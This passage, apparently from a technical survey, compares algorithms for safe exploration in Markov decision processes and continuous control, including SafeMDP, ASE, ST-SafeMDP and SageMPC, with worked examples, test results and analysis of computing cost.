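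Another reviewer objected that safety often changes abruptly, for example where a robot hits an obstacle or its arm reaches the limit of a joint, so no finite Lipschitz constant L exists. A finite L always exists on a finite set of states, but a single cliff edge can make it so large that the agent can certify almost no states as safe beyond those it started with. The reviewer suggested local Lipschitz constants, which would speed up exploration on smooth ground but require knowing in advance where the abrupt changes are.

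### When a move has several possible results

If the transitions are random but the agent knows their probabilities, the certified set S_t stays valid because it depends only on the measurements and L. The search for a way back fails because it assumes that each action leads to one state. Instead of a path, the agent needs a policy, which specifies an action for every state it might end up in.

The strictest fix is to admit a state only if some policy is certain to bring the agent back through certified states. This would preserve SafeMDP's guarantee for the whole run, but it can stop exploration altogether. Suppose that on open ground every move can slip one square to either side of its intended direction. In any area the agent might use, the northernmost row has an easternmost square. Moving north or east from that square leads out of the area, a move south can slip east, and a move west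 can slip north, so the agent cannot guarantee its return. The safe ergodic set can therefore never grow beyond the smallest rectangle around the seed, however safe the ground is.

An agent whose moves are random usually has to accept some chance of not getting back.

### Policies that can return with a set probability

Moldovan and Abbeel base their method on this chance. The agent leaves its home state s_0 under an exploration policy, and an operator recalls it at a random time T. The exploration policy is safe if some return policy takes the agent from its position at time T back to s_0 with probability at least 1 − δ. (Moldovan and Abbeel write δ for the required probability itself.) The return probability accounts for both the randomness of the moves and the agent's uncertainty about the transitions. The agent represents this uncertainty by a belief, which is a probability distribution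 over possible transition models.

The definition applies to policies because a set of safe states is no longer enough. Whether a move is safe can depend on how many times the rover makes it. Suppose a move wrecks the rover 1% of the time and the required probability of survival is 98%. The rover can make the move twice, with a 98.01% chance of survival, but a third time would lower this to 97.03%.

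The agent also cannot judge safety by averaging the models in its belief. Suppose the only way home is up a slope that the rover can either always climb or never climb, each with probability 0.5. In the average model, every attempt succeeds half the time, so ten attempts would bring the rover home with probability 99.9%, but the true probability is 50% however often it tries.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They therefore use a lower bound on the probability of return. They plan with the average model after all, but subtract a penalty for every move whose result is uncertain:

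penalty(s, a) = −Σ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − E P(s′ | s, a))]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and E is the average over the belief. On the slope, if the rover can climb it with probability m, the penalty is 2m(1 − m) per attempt. A rover that keeps trying gets a lower bound v that satisfies

v = −2m(1 − m) + m + (1 − m)v, so v = 2m − 1

The true probability is m, so the bound doubles the chance of failure from 1 − m to 2(1 − m). For example, in one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, the way back is open with probability 0.8, but their agent takes the risk only if the required probability is 0.6 or less.

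Planning then takes two stages. The first finds the best return policy and its lower bound v(s) for every state. The second finds the exploration policy that earns the most reward, including a bonus for visiting poorly known states. This policy must keep the average of v over the states where the agent might be recalled, minus the penalties for getting there, at or above 1 − δ. Moldovan and Abbeel solved both stages as linear programs whose variables describe how often the agent takes each action in each state. After each step, the agent updates its belief and solves both programs again.

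The two methods start from different knowledge.

| | SafeMDP | Moldovan and Abbeel |
|---|---|---|
| Result of each move | known and certain | uncertain, described by a belief |
| What makes a state unsafe | a safety feature below h | too low a chance of returning |
| Knowledge about unvisited states | a kernel, B and L | correlations within the belief |
| Exploration guarantee | complete up to accuracy ε | none |

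Roderick and colleagues point out that the agent must know in advance how the observable attributes of states determine the transitions. In the Mars example, the agent knows which height differences the rover can climb, so only the heights are uncertain.

Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars test covered an area of 2 by 1 kilometres over 15,000 time steps. The prior belief about terrain heights came from orbital data, and the simulated rover could also measure heights at a distance. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain, measured by the fall in the entropy (total uncertainty) of its height model.

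| Required probability of return | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned least, so safety and exploration do not always conflict. Among the safe runs, however, accepting more risk let the rover learn almost five times as much. When the required probability of safety was 1, it could not explore at all.

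The transitions in this test were unknown but not random. Whether a climb succeeded depended only on the heights, and a failed climb left the rover unharmed where it was. The test is therefore good evidence for planning under uncertainty about the terrain, but it did not include slipping.

The guarantee is also weaker than 98% over a long run. As printed, the algorithm resets home to the agent's current state before every step, so each new plan can use up the allowed risk again. If each step had a 2% chance of being irreversible, the agent would have only a 13% chance of being able to retrace its route after 100 steps. In SafeMDP, by contrast, δ bounds the probability of failure over the whole run.

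### When the agent has to learn where its moves lead

If the transitions are unknown, SafeMDP can't search for a path to a new state or back from it, because it has no graph of moves beyond the states already visited. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, instead assume that the transitions are Lipschitz continuous, so the same action taken in similar states leads to similar states, as do similar actions taken in the same state.

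Each move the agent makes then limits the possible results of others. If action a′ in state s′ led to s″, action a in state s must lead to a state within

L_s · d(s, s′) + L_a · d(a, a′)

of s″, where L_s and L_a are the Lipschitz constants for states and actions. The agent intersects these regions over all the moves it has observed, which leaves a set of possible results for every move. A state joins the safe set if some action has all its possible results inside the set. The agent repeats this until the set stops growing.

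For example, a robot on a line knows that it is safe between −2 and 2. It has seen that the action "left" takes it from 2 to 1, and L_s is 1.4. From 2.5, "left" must lead to a point between 0.3 and 1.7, so 2.5 is safe. From 3, it could lead to 2.4, which is not yet in the safe set. The first pass extends the set to about 2.7, so the second pass can add 3. Repeated passes extend the set to about 4.1 from this single observation. They stop there because "left" from any farther point could take the robot below −2, outside the safe set.

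The method uses no GP, and its guarantee holds with certainty rather than with probability 1 − δ. The guarantee requires correct constants and exact observations of where each move ends. If the robot misjudges its position, the intersection may exclude the true result. A ledge would break the Lipschitz assumption, because two almost identical steps can end at very different heights.

Bıyık and colleagues count a state as safe if the robot can return from it to the initial safe set. This definition removes the need for a separate safety feature, which they say is often hard to define. But it cannot represent harm that leaves the robot able to move, such as radiation that slowly damages its electronics.

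To choose a move, the program calculates how many possible results the move would rule out on average, over all states and actions, and divides this by the number of steps needed to reach the move's starting state and make the move. The robot therefore takes distance into account, unlike SafeMDP's. Bıyık and colleagues prove that exploration is safe, but not that it is complete.

The method was tested in two simulated one-dimensional worlds. In the first, mud slows the robot's jumps and traps it if it goes more than 9 units from the centre. A robot exploring at random got trapped after a few actions. The method expanded the safe set more efficiently than choosing safe actions at random or choosing the action with the largest expected expansion.

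In the second world, the robot makes short jumps on hills that become too steep to return from. The method again did best, but no method found the whole safe region within 600 actions. A robot that always sought the largest immediate expansion explored nearly all of one side, then got stuck near its edge. It was still there after 2,000 actions, with most of the other side unexplored. SafeMDP also favours information over immediate expansion, though only when choosing among its expanders, and this result supports that choice.

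### Learning random moves by analogy

Roderick and colleagues address transitions that are both unknown and random. Their agent knows from the start which actions are immediately dangerous, because those have negative rewards. It doesn't know which harmless-looking actions will later leave it with only dangerous ones. In SafeMDP, by contrast, the agent knows where every move leads but not which states are dangerous.

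The ASE (analogous safe-state exploration) algorithm learns about risky moves from similar safe ones. In the paper's example, a tightrope walker learns how to cross a high rope by practising on one a few feet off the ground. This works because a step changes the walker's position in the same way on both ropes. Formally, the agent has a function that matches the results of one move with those of another, and a bound Δ on the total difference between the probabilities of matched results.

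The guarantee rests on five assumptions:

- The agent starts with a safe set of moves that never lead out of the set and that let it travel between any two of its states.
- It can also travel safely between any two states in the largest set from which it can return with certainty.
- Such trips have at least a 50% chance of succeeding within a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions.
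- Every possible result of a move has a probability of at least τ, and the agent knows τ.
- Wherever the safe set could grow, there is a return path on which every new move has a counterpart in the current safe set with Δ at most τ/4.

The minimum probability τ lets the agent rule out a disaster it has never seen. If τ is 0.1, a possible result has less than a 1% chance of not appearing in 44 trials. If τ is 0.01, the agent needs 459 trials for the same confidence, and if it knows no minimum, no number of trials is enough. The limit on Δ extends this reasoning to moves the agent has never made. If the practice move cannot produce a particular result, the real move produces it with probability at most τ/4. Since every possible result has a probability of at least τ, the real move cannot produce it either.

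With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent then never takes a dangerous action. A polynomial also bounds the number of steps on which its policy is more than ε worse than the best safe policy. The bound is very loose. With 100 states, four actions, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives more than 10¹⁵ steps even if all its hidden constants equal 1. Roderick and colleagues note that they did not aim for a tight bound, and that the formula does not reflect the benefit of directing exploration towards a goal.

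The assumption about return paths is the most demanding. It requires that the agent can safely practise something analogous to every risky action it needs to take, which holds for the tightrope but not for a rover facing an unfamiliar kind of terrain. SafeMDP does not need this assumption because its guarantee covers only the states that Lipschitz steps can certify as safe. ASE has to match the best policy on the whole truly safe set, so its analogies must be able to reach all of that set.

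Like GoOSE, ASE expands its safe set only where the goal requires it. The agent plans an optimistic route and follows it if every move is in the safe set. Otherwise it tries the moves that could establish a way back from the parts of the route outside the safe set.

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE on a grid with five islands surrounded by dangerous states and in a platform game where a bad jump leads to a fall. The three methods without a safety rule reached these numbers of unsafe states on average:

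| Method | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE, which explores towards the goal | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max, which explores everywhere | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy, which sometimes acts at random | 915 | 768 |

ASE and three other methods restricted to the same kind of safe set reached no unsafe states, but ASE made far fewer poor choices than the other three before it settled on a good policy. Roderick and colleagues built those three methods themselves because they found no existing algorithm for the task. The results are good evidence for goal-directed exploration, but each comparison covered only five trials, in worlds designed to contain useful analogies.

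### Continuous motion with random disturbances

A drone in turbulent air moves continuously rather than from square to square. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) models such systems with a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous motion with continuous random disturbances. The agent knows which positions are safe, but not how the system moves.

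The agent chooses among control programs, each described by a few parameters θ. For every program and time, it learns the probability that the system is in the safe region and the probability that it is in a region from which an operator can reset it to the start. The agent runs a program many times, estimates both probabilities from the trajectories, and uses a kernel to predict them for untried programs. It may try a new program only if the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough. Among the permitted combinations of program and time, it picks the most uncertain one.

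Moving the uncertainty into the safety feature does work in this form. The feature is now the probability that a whole program is safe, so the agent doesn't need to predict each move. But the system returns to the start after every run, which makes this a bandit problem again, like SafeOpt's. A rover that no operator can reset still needs to be able to get back on its own.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues define safety as a high probability of being in the safe region at each moment, which does not imply a high probability of staying there throughout. If a different 5% of trajectories were outside the region in each of 20 successive intervals, the system would be 95% safe at every moment, yet every trajectory would be unsafe at some point. For a machine that cannot survive one error, the right quantity to learn would be the probability of staying safe for the whole run.

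High safety requirements also take many runs to verify. An agent would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a single program is safe at least 99.9% of the time. The kernel reduces this number by sharing data between programs, but the confidence bounds again depend on a norm bound that someone has to supply. Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove safety and show that learning is faster for smoother systems. They tested the method on a simulated two-dimensional system.

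### When safety changes over time

Sunlight near the Moon's south pole shifts as the Moon turns, and a solar-powered rover that ends up in shadow may lose power. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* adapts SafeMDP to such cases with an algorithm called ST-SafeMDP. The transitions are still known and deterministic, but the safety feature r(s, t) depends on time.

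The GP's kernel is the sum of a kernel for places, a kernel for times, and a product of two further kernels, one for places and one for times. The place kernel describes a permanent pattern, the time kernel describes changes that affect all places equally, and the product describes local changes. A reading becomes less informative with age, as it does with distance. With the kernel exp(−(d² + τ²)/8), where τ is the time difference in steps, a delay of one step weakens a reading as much as a distance of one unit. In the first numerical example, a reading of 1.2 would therefore still certify its own state one step later, but not two steps later.

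The certification rule has a Lipschitz constant for time as well, written L_time here:

S_t = { s : l_t(s′, t − 1) − L·d(s, s′) − L_time ≥ h for some s′ in Ŝ_(t−1) }

A lower bound therefore falls by L_time with each time step. If the bound was 0.8 at the last measurement, with h = 0 and both constants at 0.1, the state stays certified for 8 steps and its neighbour at distance 1 for 7. The agent can still intersect successive intervals for the same state at the same time, but an old lower bound does not carry over to a later time. If the agent knows only that r is at least h at the seed, the rule no longer certifies the seed after one step, so the seed needs a margin of safety.

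Expiring certificates undermine SafeMDP's way back, because the previous safe set may be unsafe by the time the agent returns to it. ST-SafeMDP instead requires a move into the next safe set, Ŝ_(t+1). This is circular, since Ŝ_(t+1) depends in turn on Ŝ_(t+2). The algorithm therefore uses the states that it can already certify for time t + 1, which means subtracting L_time twice. (The printed rule also accepts a state that will itself still be safe at t + 1. That is correct only if the agent can wait there, as it could in the grid test.)

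This rule covers only the next step. A rover on a shrinking patch of light may have a safe next move at every step until the patch disappears. A stronger rule would require a sequence of moves that ends in a permanently safe place, with each move certified safe for its time of arrival. Without such a place, no guarantee can last longer than the certificates the current data support.

ST-SafeMDP's safety theorem guarantees that a state the agent picks from Ŝ_t is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, but it does not guarantee that Ŝ_t contains a state the agent can move to. There is no theorem on complete exploration. SafeMDP's definition of complete exploration would not fit, because the set of states the agent should find keeps changing.

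The guarantee also weakens over long missions. ST-SafeMDP uses SafeMDP's confidence factor β_t, which grows with the information capacity γ_t. In a fixed world with finitely many states, γ_t grows only logarithmically. If safety keeps changing unpredictably, each step brings new information and γ_t grows in proportion to t. Old readings also become less informative, so the uncertainty about each state never falls to zero. The intervals √β_t · σ_t(s) therefore eventually become too wide to certify anything. The paper bounds γ_t, but for the product kernel this bound increases with the rank of the time kernel, which for a squared-exponential kernel equals the number of time steps.

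The agent moves one step at a time and measures at every state it enters. It tries to keep as many states certified as possible over the rest of the mission, even if future readings are unfavourable. Among the expanders it can reach in one move, it picks the one with the highest sum of predicted safety and three times the interval width. It favours high predicted safety because a certificate with a larger margin lasts longer.

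The paper reports tests on 100 random 20-by-20 grids and on one simulated 15-day mission on a square kilometre near the lunar south pole. The rover needed a minimum level of light. In the table, precision is the share of states judged safe that were safe, and recall is the share of safe states that the agent identified.

| Method | Failures, 100 grids | Precision, grids | Recall, grids | Unsafe actions, Moon | Precision, Moon | Recall, Moon |
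|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Place and time kernels without the product | 25 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 14 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Place kernel only | 36 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Random moves | 100 | – | – | 47 | – | – |

An agent is clearly unsafe if it treats a changing environment as fixed, and only slightly safer if it assumes that every place changes in the same way. ST-SafeMDP had no failures, but it used a fixed factor of β_t = 2, which the theorem does not cover.

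Each new grid map was the previous one plus a random multiple of the original. If that multiple was the same for all squares, as the formula suggests, the map was only scaled up and down, so safe ground could grow or shrink but not move. The lunar test is more realistic, because shadows do move. Its 200 maps were interpolated from five real images, with about 50 steps between images if they were evenly spaced. A square that went from the brightest to the darkest value in that time would change by 0.04 per step, four times the assumed L_time of 0.01. Squares at the edge of a moving shadow may well have exceeded this limit, and correct certificates matter most for a rover there.

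## Computing cost and the size of problem that can be handled

In each iteration, SafeMDP updates its confidence bounds and safe sets for the whole map. This update can take milliseconds on a map with a few thousand states, but finer grids and extra dimensions multiply the number of states so quickly that the method becomes impractical.

### One iteration on the Mars map

The Mars map has 120 × 70 = 8,400 squares. Because safety there depends on the move, each square also has four action-states, one for each move. Counting moves off the edge of the map, this gives 42,000 states in total. Each physical move becomes two moves in the larger MDP, which therefore has 67,200 moves.

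The usual objection to GPs is that the computation they need grows with the cube of the number of readings, t. Factorising the t-by-t covariance matrix takes about t³/3 operations, which is 48 million after 525 readings. Computing the variances takes more, because each square needs another t² operations, or 2.3 billion for the whole map.

A program can avoid both costs by updating the previous posterior. Let k_(t−1)(s, s_t) be the posterior covariance between square s and the newly measured square s_t. The new reading lowers the variance at s to

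σ_t²(s) = σ_(t−1)²(s) − a_t(s)², with a_t(s) = k_(t−1)(s, s_t) / √(σ_(t−1)²(s_t) + σ²)

The covariance k_(t−1)(s, s_t) is the prior covariance minus the sum of a_j(s)·a_j(s_t) over all earlier readings j. If the program stores the a_j values, an update takes about t operations per square, or 4.4 million in total for the 525th reading. Each new reading lowers the variance of the height difference between s and s′ by (a_t(s) − a_t(s′))², so updating the moves adds little computation. The shortcut fails if the kernel's parameters change during the run, because the stored values become invalid.

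The expander test also looks like a bottleneck. Turchetta and colleagues define the test by counting the uncertified states that each state could certify. There are 42,000² ≈ 1.8 billion pairs of states, and a table of their distances would fill 14 gigabytes. Only pairs of a state in Ŝ_t and an uncertified state matter, but these can make up a quarter of the total.

A state is an expander exactly when it could certify at least one uncertified state, so the agent doesn't need to count how many it could certify. Checking the nearest uncertified state is enough, which requires only one distance per state. On a grid, standard image-processing methods can find the distance from every cell to the nearest uncertified cell in time proportional to the number of cells. For moves, the program can do this separately for each direction of travel, since a safe climb north is little evidence that a climb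 south is safe.

The agent measures only the expander with the widest interval, so another shortcut is to test states from the widest interval down and stop at the first expander. SafeOpt, a public library for the bandit version of the problem, can compute the full set of expanders, but its documentation describes this option as useful only for plotting.

The table compares direct and faster methods for each step on the Mars map after 525 readings. The counts leave out small constant factors.

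| Step | Direct method | Operations | Faster method | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bounds | recompute the GP | 2.4 billion | add one reading | 4.4 million |
| Expander test | compare all pairs | 1.8 billion | find the nearest uncertified state | 42,000 |
| Return search | check every move in every pass | up to 2.8 billion | follow each move backward once | 67,200 |
| Shortest path | Dijkstra's algorithm | 1.7 million | breadth-first search | 67,200 |

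Breadth-first search is enough to find the shortest path if all moves have the same weight. At a billion operations per second, 525 iterations would take at most about an hour with the direct methods and a few seconds with the faster ones. Both times are short compared with the time a rover needs to drive between measurements.

The released code, SafeMDP (2016), has separate methods for updating the confidence intervals, updating the sets and choosing the target, so a user could speed up one without rewriting the others. Its kernel for height differences also has a *Kdiag* method, which by GPy's naming convention returns only the variances. The full covariance matrix of the 33,600 moves would have 1.1 billion entries.

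Computing time also depends on the algorithm. In the shortest-path tests, GoOSE took less time per iteration than SafeMDP, and SafeExpOpt-MDP took several times more.

### When the number of readings is very large

Wachi and colleagues see an inconsistency in GP-based exploration, because its guarantees of completeness and optimality hold only after many samples, while the computation a GP needs grows with the number of samples. In the earlier 100-state example, the limit was 6.6 million measurements even with a modern confidence factor. A matrix with a row and a column for each measurement would need about 350 terabytes.

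On a finite set of states, this problem is avoidable. The program can store the posterior covariance between every pair of states and correct the whole table after each reading:

k_t(s, s′) = k_(t−1)(s, s′) − a_t(s)·a_t(s′)

An update then takes n² operations for n states, regardless of how many readings came before. With 100 states that is 10,000 operations, so 6.6 million readings would take only about a minute to process. The Mars map would need 71 million operations per reading and about 560 megabytes of memory. Wachi and colleagues' objection therefore applies to maps with so many states that even a table of all pairs of states is too large.

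### Growth with dimension

A rover's position has two coordinates, but the state of a moving vehicle also includes its heading and speed, and the state of a robot arm includes an angle and a speed for each joint. With 100 grid points per axis, the number of states is 100 raised to the number of dimensions. The table's figures are based on 525 readings and a billion operations per second.

| Dimensions | States | Memory for the stored GP values | One GP update | All-pairs expander test |
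|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 42 megabytes | 5 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 420 gigabytes | 53 seconds | 116 days |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4.2 petabytes | 6 days | 32 million years |

Better algorithms make four dimensions conceivable, but not six, and they don't reduce the number of readings the agent needs. If each reading gives information about a tenth of each axis, the agent needs roughly 100 readings to cover two dimensions, 10,000 to cover four and a million to cover six.

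The GP has fewer points to cover if safety depends on only some of the coordinates. Whether a car hits an obstacle depends mainly on its position, so the GP needs to cover only 10⁴ positions. The search for a way back must still cover all 10⁸ combinations of position, heading and speed, because a car moving fast towards a wall may be unable to stop in time. With five moves per state, that search takes half a second for a car with four coordinates and 50 seconds for one with five.

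Motion also fits a grid badly. A car that starts at one grid point and steers left for a tenth of a second will rarely end exactly at another. Rounding its position to the nearest point introduces an error in almost every move, but SafeMDP's proof assumes that the agent knows exactly where its moves lead.

Other grid-based safety methods have the same difficulty. One is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that computes the set of states from which a system can stay safe. Shih, Meier and Rai note in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that engineers often compute these sets before the robot starts because computing them takes a long time, and that the sets become inaccurate if the robot then moves differently than expected.

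### The choice of grid spacing

A coarser grid has fewer states but can stop exploration. To certify a neighbour at spacing Δ by a Lipschitz step, the agent needs a lower bound of at least h + L·Δ. SafeMDP's guarantee of complete exploration covers such a step only if the true value is at least h + L·Δ + ε. For example, a grid over a 100 by 100 metre area has about 10,000/Δ² states, with Δ in metres. If L = 0.5 per metre and ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires a true value at least 0.5Δ + 0.1 above h.

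| Spacing | States | Margin above h that the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2,500 | 1.10 |
| 1 m | 10,000 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 m | 40,000 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 m | 250,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 m | 1,000,000 | 0.15 |

A rover on a one-metre grid may never leave the seed if the only route out has a margin of 0.3, even though that route is safe. A spacing of 0.2 metres would let the rover leave but needs 25 times as many states. Making the spacing much smaller than ε/L, which is 0.2 metres here, has little benefit because the required margin never falls below ε.

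Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of states by 4 in two dimensions, 16 in four and 64 in six. It also raises SafeMDP's bound on the number of measurements, which is proportional to the number of states in R̄_0(S_0), even though the terrain is no harder to learn.

The ground between grid points needs a margin too. If two neighbouring points are both certified at exactly h, the Lipschitz condition allows the point halfway between them to be as low as h − L·Δ/2. With a one-metre grid and L = 0.5, that is 0.25 below the threshold. Raising the threshold by L·Δ/2 allows for this, but makes the set even harder to expand on a coarse grid.

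For slopes, a finer grid has another drawback. Turchetta and colleagues set the Mars threshold at −Δ·tan 25°, so the permitted rise shrinks with the spacing, from 47 centimetres on a one-metre grid to 4.7 centimetres on a ten-centimetre grid. The noise in the difference between two height readings is about 10.6 centimetres at any spacing. On the ten-centimetre grid, the agent would therefore have to infer each slope from many readings or from readings further apart. Their remark that a finer grid would permit more cautious parameters is plausible, but sensor noise limits this benefit.

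### Features in place of a Gaussian process

SPO-LF, the algorithm that predicts reward and safety from features such as camera or laser readings, replaces the GP with a small table. If each state has m features, collected in a vector φ(s), the program keeps the m-by-m matrix

W_t = Σ φ(s_τ)φ(s_τ)ᵀ

summed over the states visited so far. The uncertainty about a state with known features is then proportional to √(φ(s)ᵀ W_t⁻¹ φ(s)). A new reading adds one term to the sum, and the most expensive step in computing the bounds takes about m³ operations, whatever the number of states or readings. With the five features of Wachi and colleagues' grid test, m³ is only 125.

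Wachi and colleagues found that SPO-LF could handle larger grids than the GP-based methods, which did not finish in a reasonable time on grids such as 150 by 150. They ran these experiments on a server processor with 512 gigabytes of memory. But SafeMDP, SafeExpOpt-MDP and GoOSE all ran on the largest Mars maps in the GoOSE tests, which were also 150 by 150. The limit that Wachi and colleagues found therefore probably reflects their implementation and the planning for reward more than GPs themselves. With incremental updates, a GP needs about 9 million operations on such a grid after 400 readings, while SPO-LF needs about 560,000 to compute the bound at every state. This is a useful saving, but the GP calculation is also feasible at this size.

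SPO-LF still has to plan over every state. Its largest reported test of reward and safety used Safety-Gym, a continuous simulated environment in which a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazards. Wachi and colleagues divided the environment into a 50 by 50 grid and ran SPO-LF and three deep reinforcement learning methods 200 times each. SPO-LF collected about as much reward as the other methods and took no unsafe actions, while the others took unsafe actions as they learned.

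The theory may not cover that result. This test uses a sigmoid function to link features to safety, and for that function the theorem requires W_t to be large before the confidence intervals hold. With three features, a noise of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires at least about 9,000 samples, though a much more accurate sensor would lower the number. The agent started with 40 samples from a practice environment that had one goal and one hazard. For the linear function in the grid test, the condition places almost no demand on the data.

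SPO-LF needs less computation, but it depends on sensed features and initial data and no longer guarantees complete exploration. Wachi and colleagues call the method "still far from practical" for real applications with continuous states and actions.

Replacing the GP with Murali and colleagues' local weighted averages, described earlier, also reduces computation. The averages need no matrix, and a new reading changes the bounds only at nearby states. But an average cannot use a trend across several readings to certify the next square, as the GP did in the first numerical example. The method also still uses a grid, so it scales poorly with dimension.

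### Planning without a grid

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) introduced SageMPC, which still uses a GP but not a grid. The vehicle moves continuously according to known equations of motion. The program checks the lower bound only at points along the route it is planning, rather than listing all the certified states.

The program first finds an optimistic goal, the best place the vehicle could still turn out to be able to reach and return from safely. If a certified place is at least as good, the vehicle goes there and stops. Otherwise, the program plans a trajectory that meets these conditions:

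- It starts at the vehicle's current state and follows the equations of motion.
- The lower bound on the safety feature is at least h at each of H points along it.
- It passes through a place where the confidence interval is at least ε wide, as close to the goal as possible.
- It ends in a set of states where the vehicle can safely remain, within a time limit T.

The last condition replaces SafeMDP's return search. The vehicle drives to the measurement point, takes a reading and plans again from there, so it rarely has to complete the return. If it can't reach any place that is uncertain enough, it goes back to the safe set and plans from there.

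For a car with four coordinates and two controls, a plan with H = 25 points has about 180 unknowns, compared with 10⁸ states on a grid. Prajapat and colleagues solved these problems with sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly replaces a hard optimisation problem with a simpler approximation. Each iteration took 9.82 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor, and each plan took at most 20 iterations. The slowest solution took 258.7 milliseconds, in an environment where the car had collected 146 readings while driving around a large obstacle.

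The car was tested in three simulated worlds: one with many small obstacles, one with a single large obstacle, and one where the goal was unsafe. It reached the goal in the first two and stopped at the best safe place in the third, without violating a safety constraint. A vehicle with five coordinates, which could turn on the spot, explored 10 random worlds four times each and covered all the ground it could safely reach. Replanning after each reading was faster than returning to the start, and a version that also used the true Lipschitz constant was faster still.

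In all these tests, the unknown safety feature depended only on two position coordinates. The results are therefore good evidence that the method can plan complicated motion, but they don't show that it can learn a safety feature with four or five inputs, which would need many more readings.

Dropping the grid also improves the theorem. Each measurement takes place where the interval is at least ε wide, so the information bound from SafeMDP's proof gives

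t·ε² ≤ Σ w_τ(s_τ)² ≤ C β_t γ_t

for the whole run. The number of states no longer appears, because the count does not restart whenever the safe set grows. The same argument would work for SafeMDP, since it too measures only expanders wider than ε. In the 100-state example, it would lower the limit from 6.6 million measurements to about 42,000.

On a continuous domain, Prajapat and colleagues have to assume that β_t γ_t grows more slowly than t, which a finite set of states guarantees. They use the same confidence factor as the GoOSE paper, with the same mismatch with the GP's noise variance. They fix β_t at 3 in their experiments.

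The guarantee of complete exploration also assumes that every planning problem is solved correctly, which sequential quadratic programming with a limit of 20 iterations cannot ensure. A graph search finds a safe path if one exists, but sequential quadratic programming searches near its starting guess and can miss a safe trajectory elsewhere. Such a failure would make the car miss safe ground rather than enter unsafe ground.

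The safety guarantee has a smaller gap, because the program checks the lower bound only at the H points and may set unequal time steps between them. A fast car could therefore cross a narrow unsafe strip between two checks. As on a grid, a margin based on L and the distance between checks would prevent this, but a larger margin would again make exploration harder.

Returning to safety is also easier for the car than for the rover. A stationary car is safe anywhere on certified ground, so the program only has to show that the car can stop there, which permits the short plans of 25 points. The theory also assumes that the vehicle can travel between any two places in its safe set. That holds for a car on flat ground, but a crater that a rover can enter and not leave would violate it.

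Brogat-Motte and colleagues avoid a grid of states in another way, by learning the safety of whole control programs. Their search covers the control parameters and two times, one for the measurement and one for the end of the run, so its size depends on the number of control parameters and not on the number of coordinates of the system. The search can use a grid or follow gradients. With two control parameters, a grid with 100 points per axis would have 10⁸ entries. The theory also assumes that the system's behaviour is smoother when there are more coordinates or control parameters.
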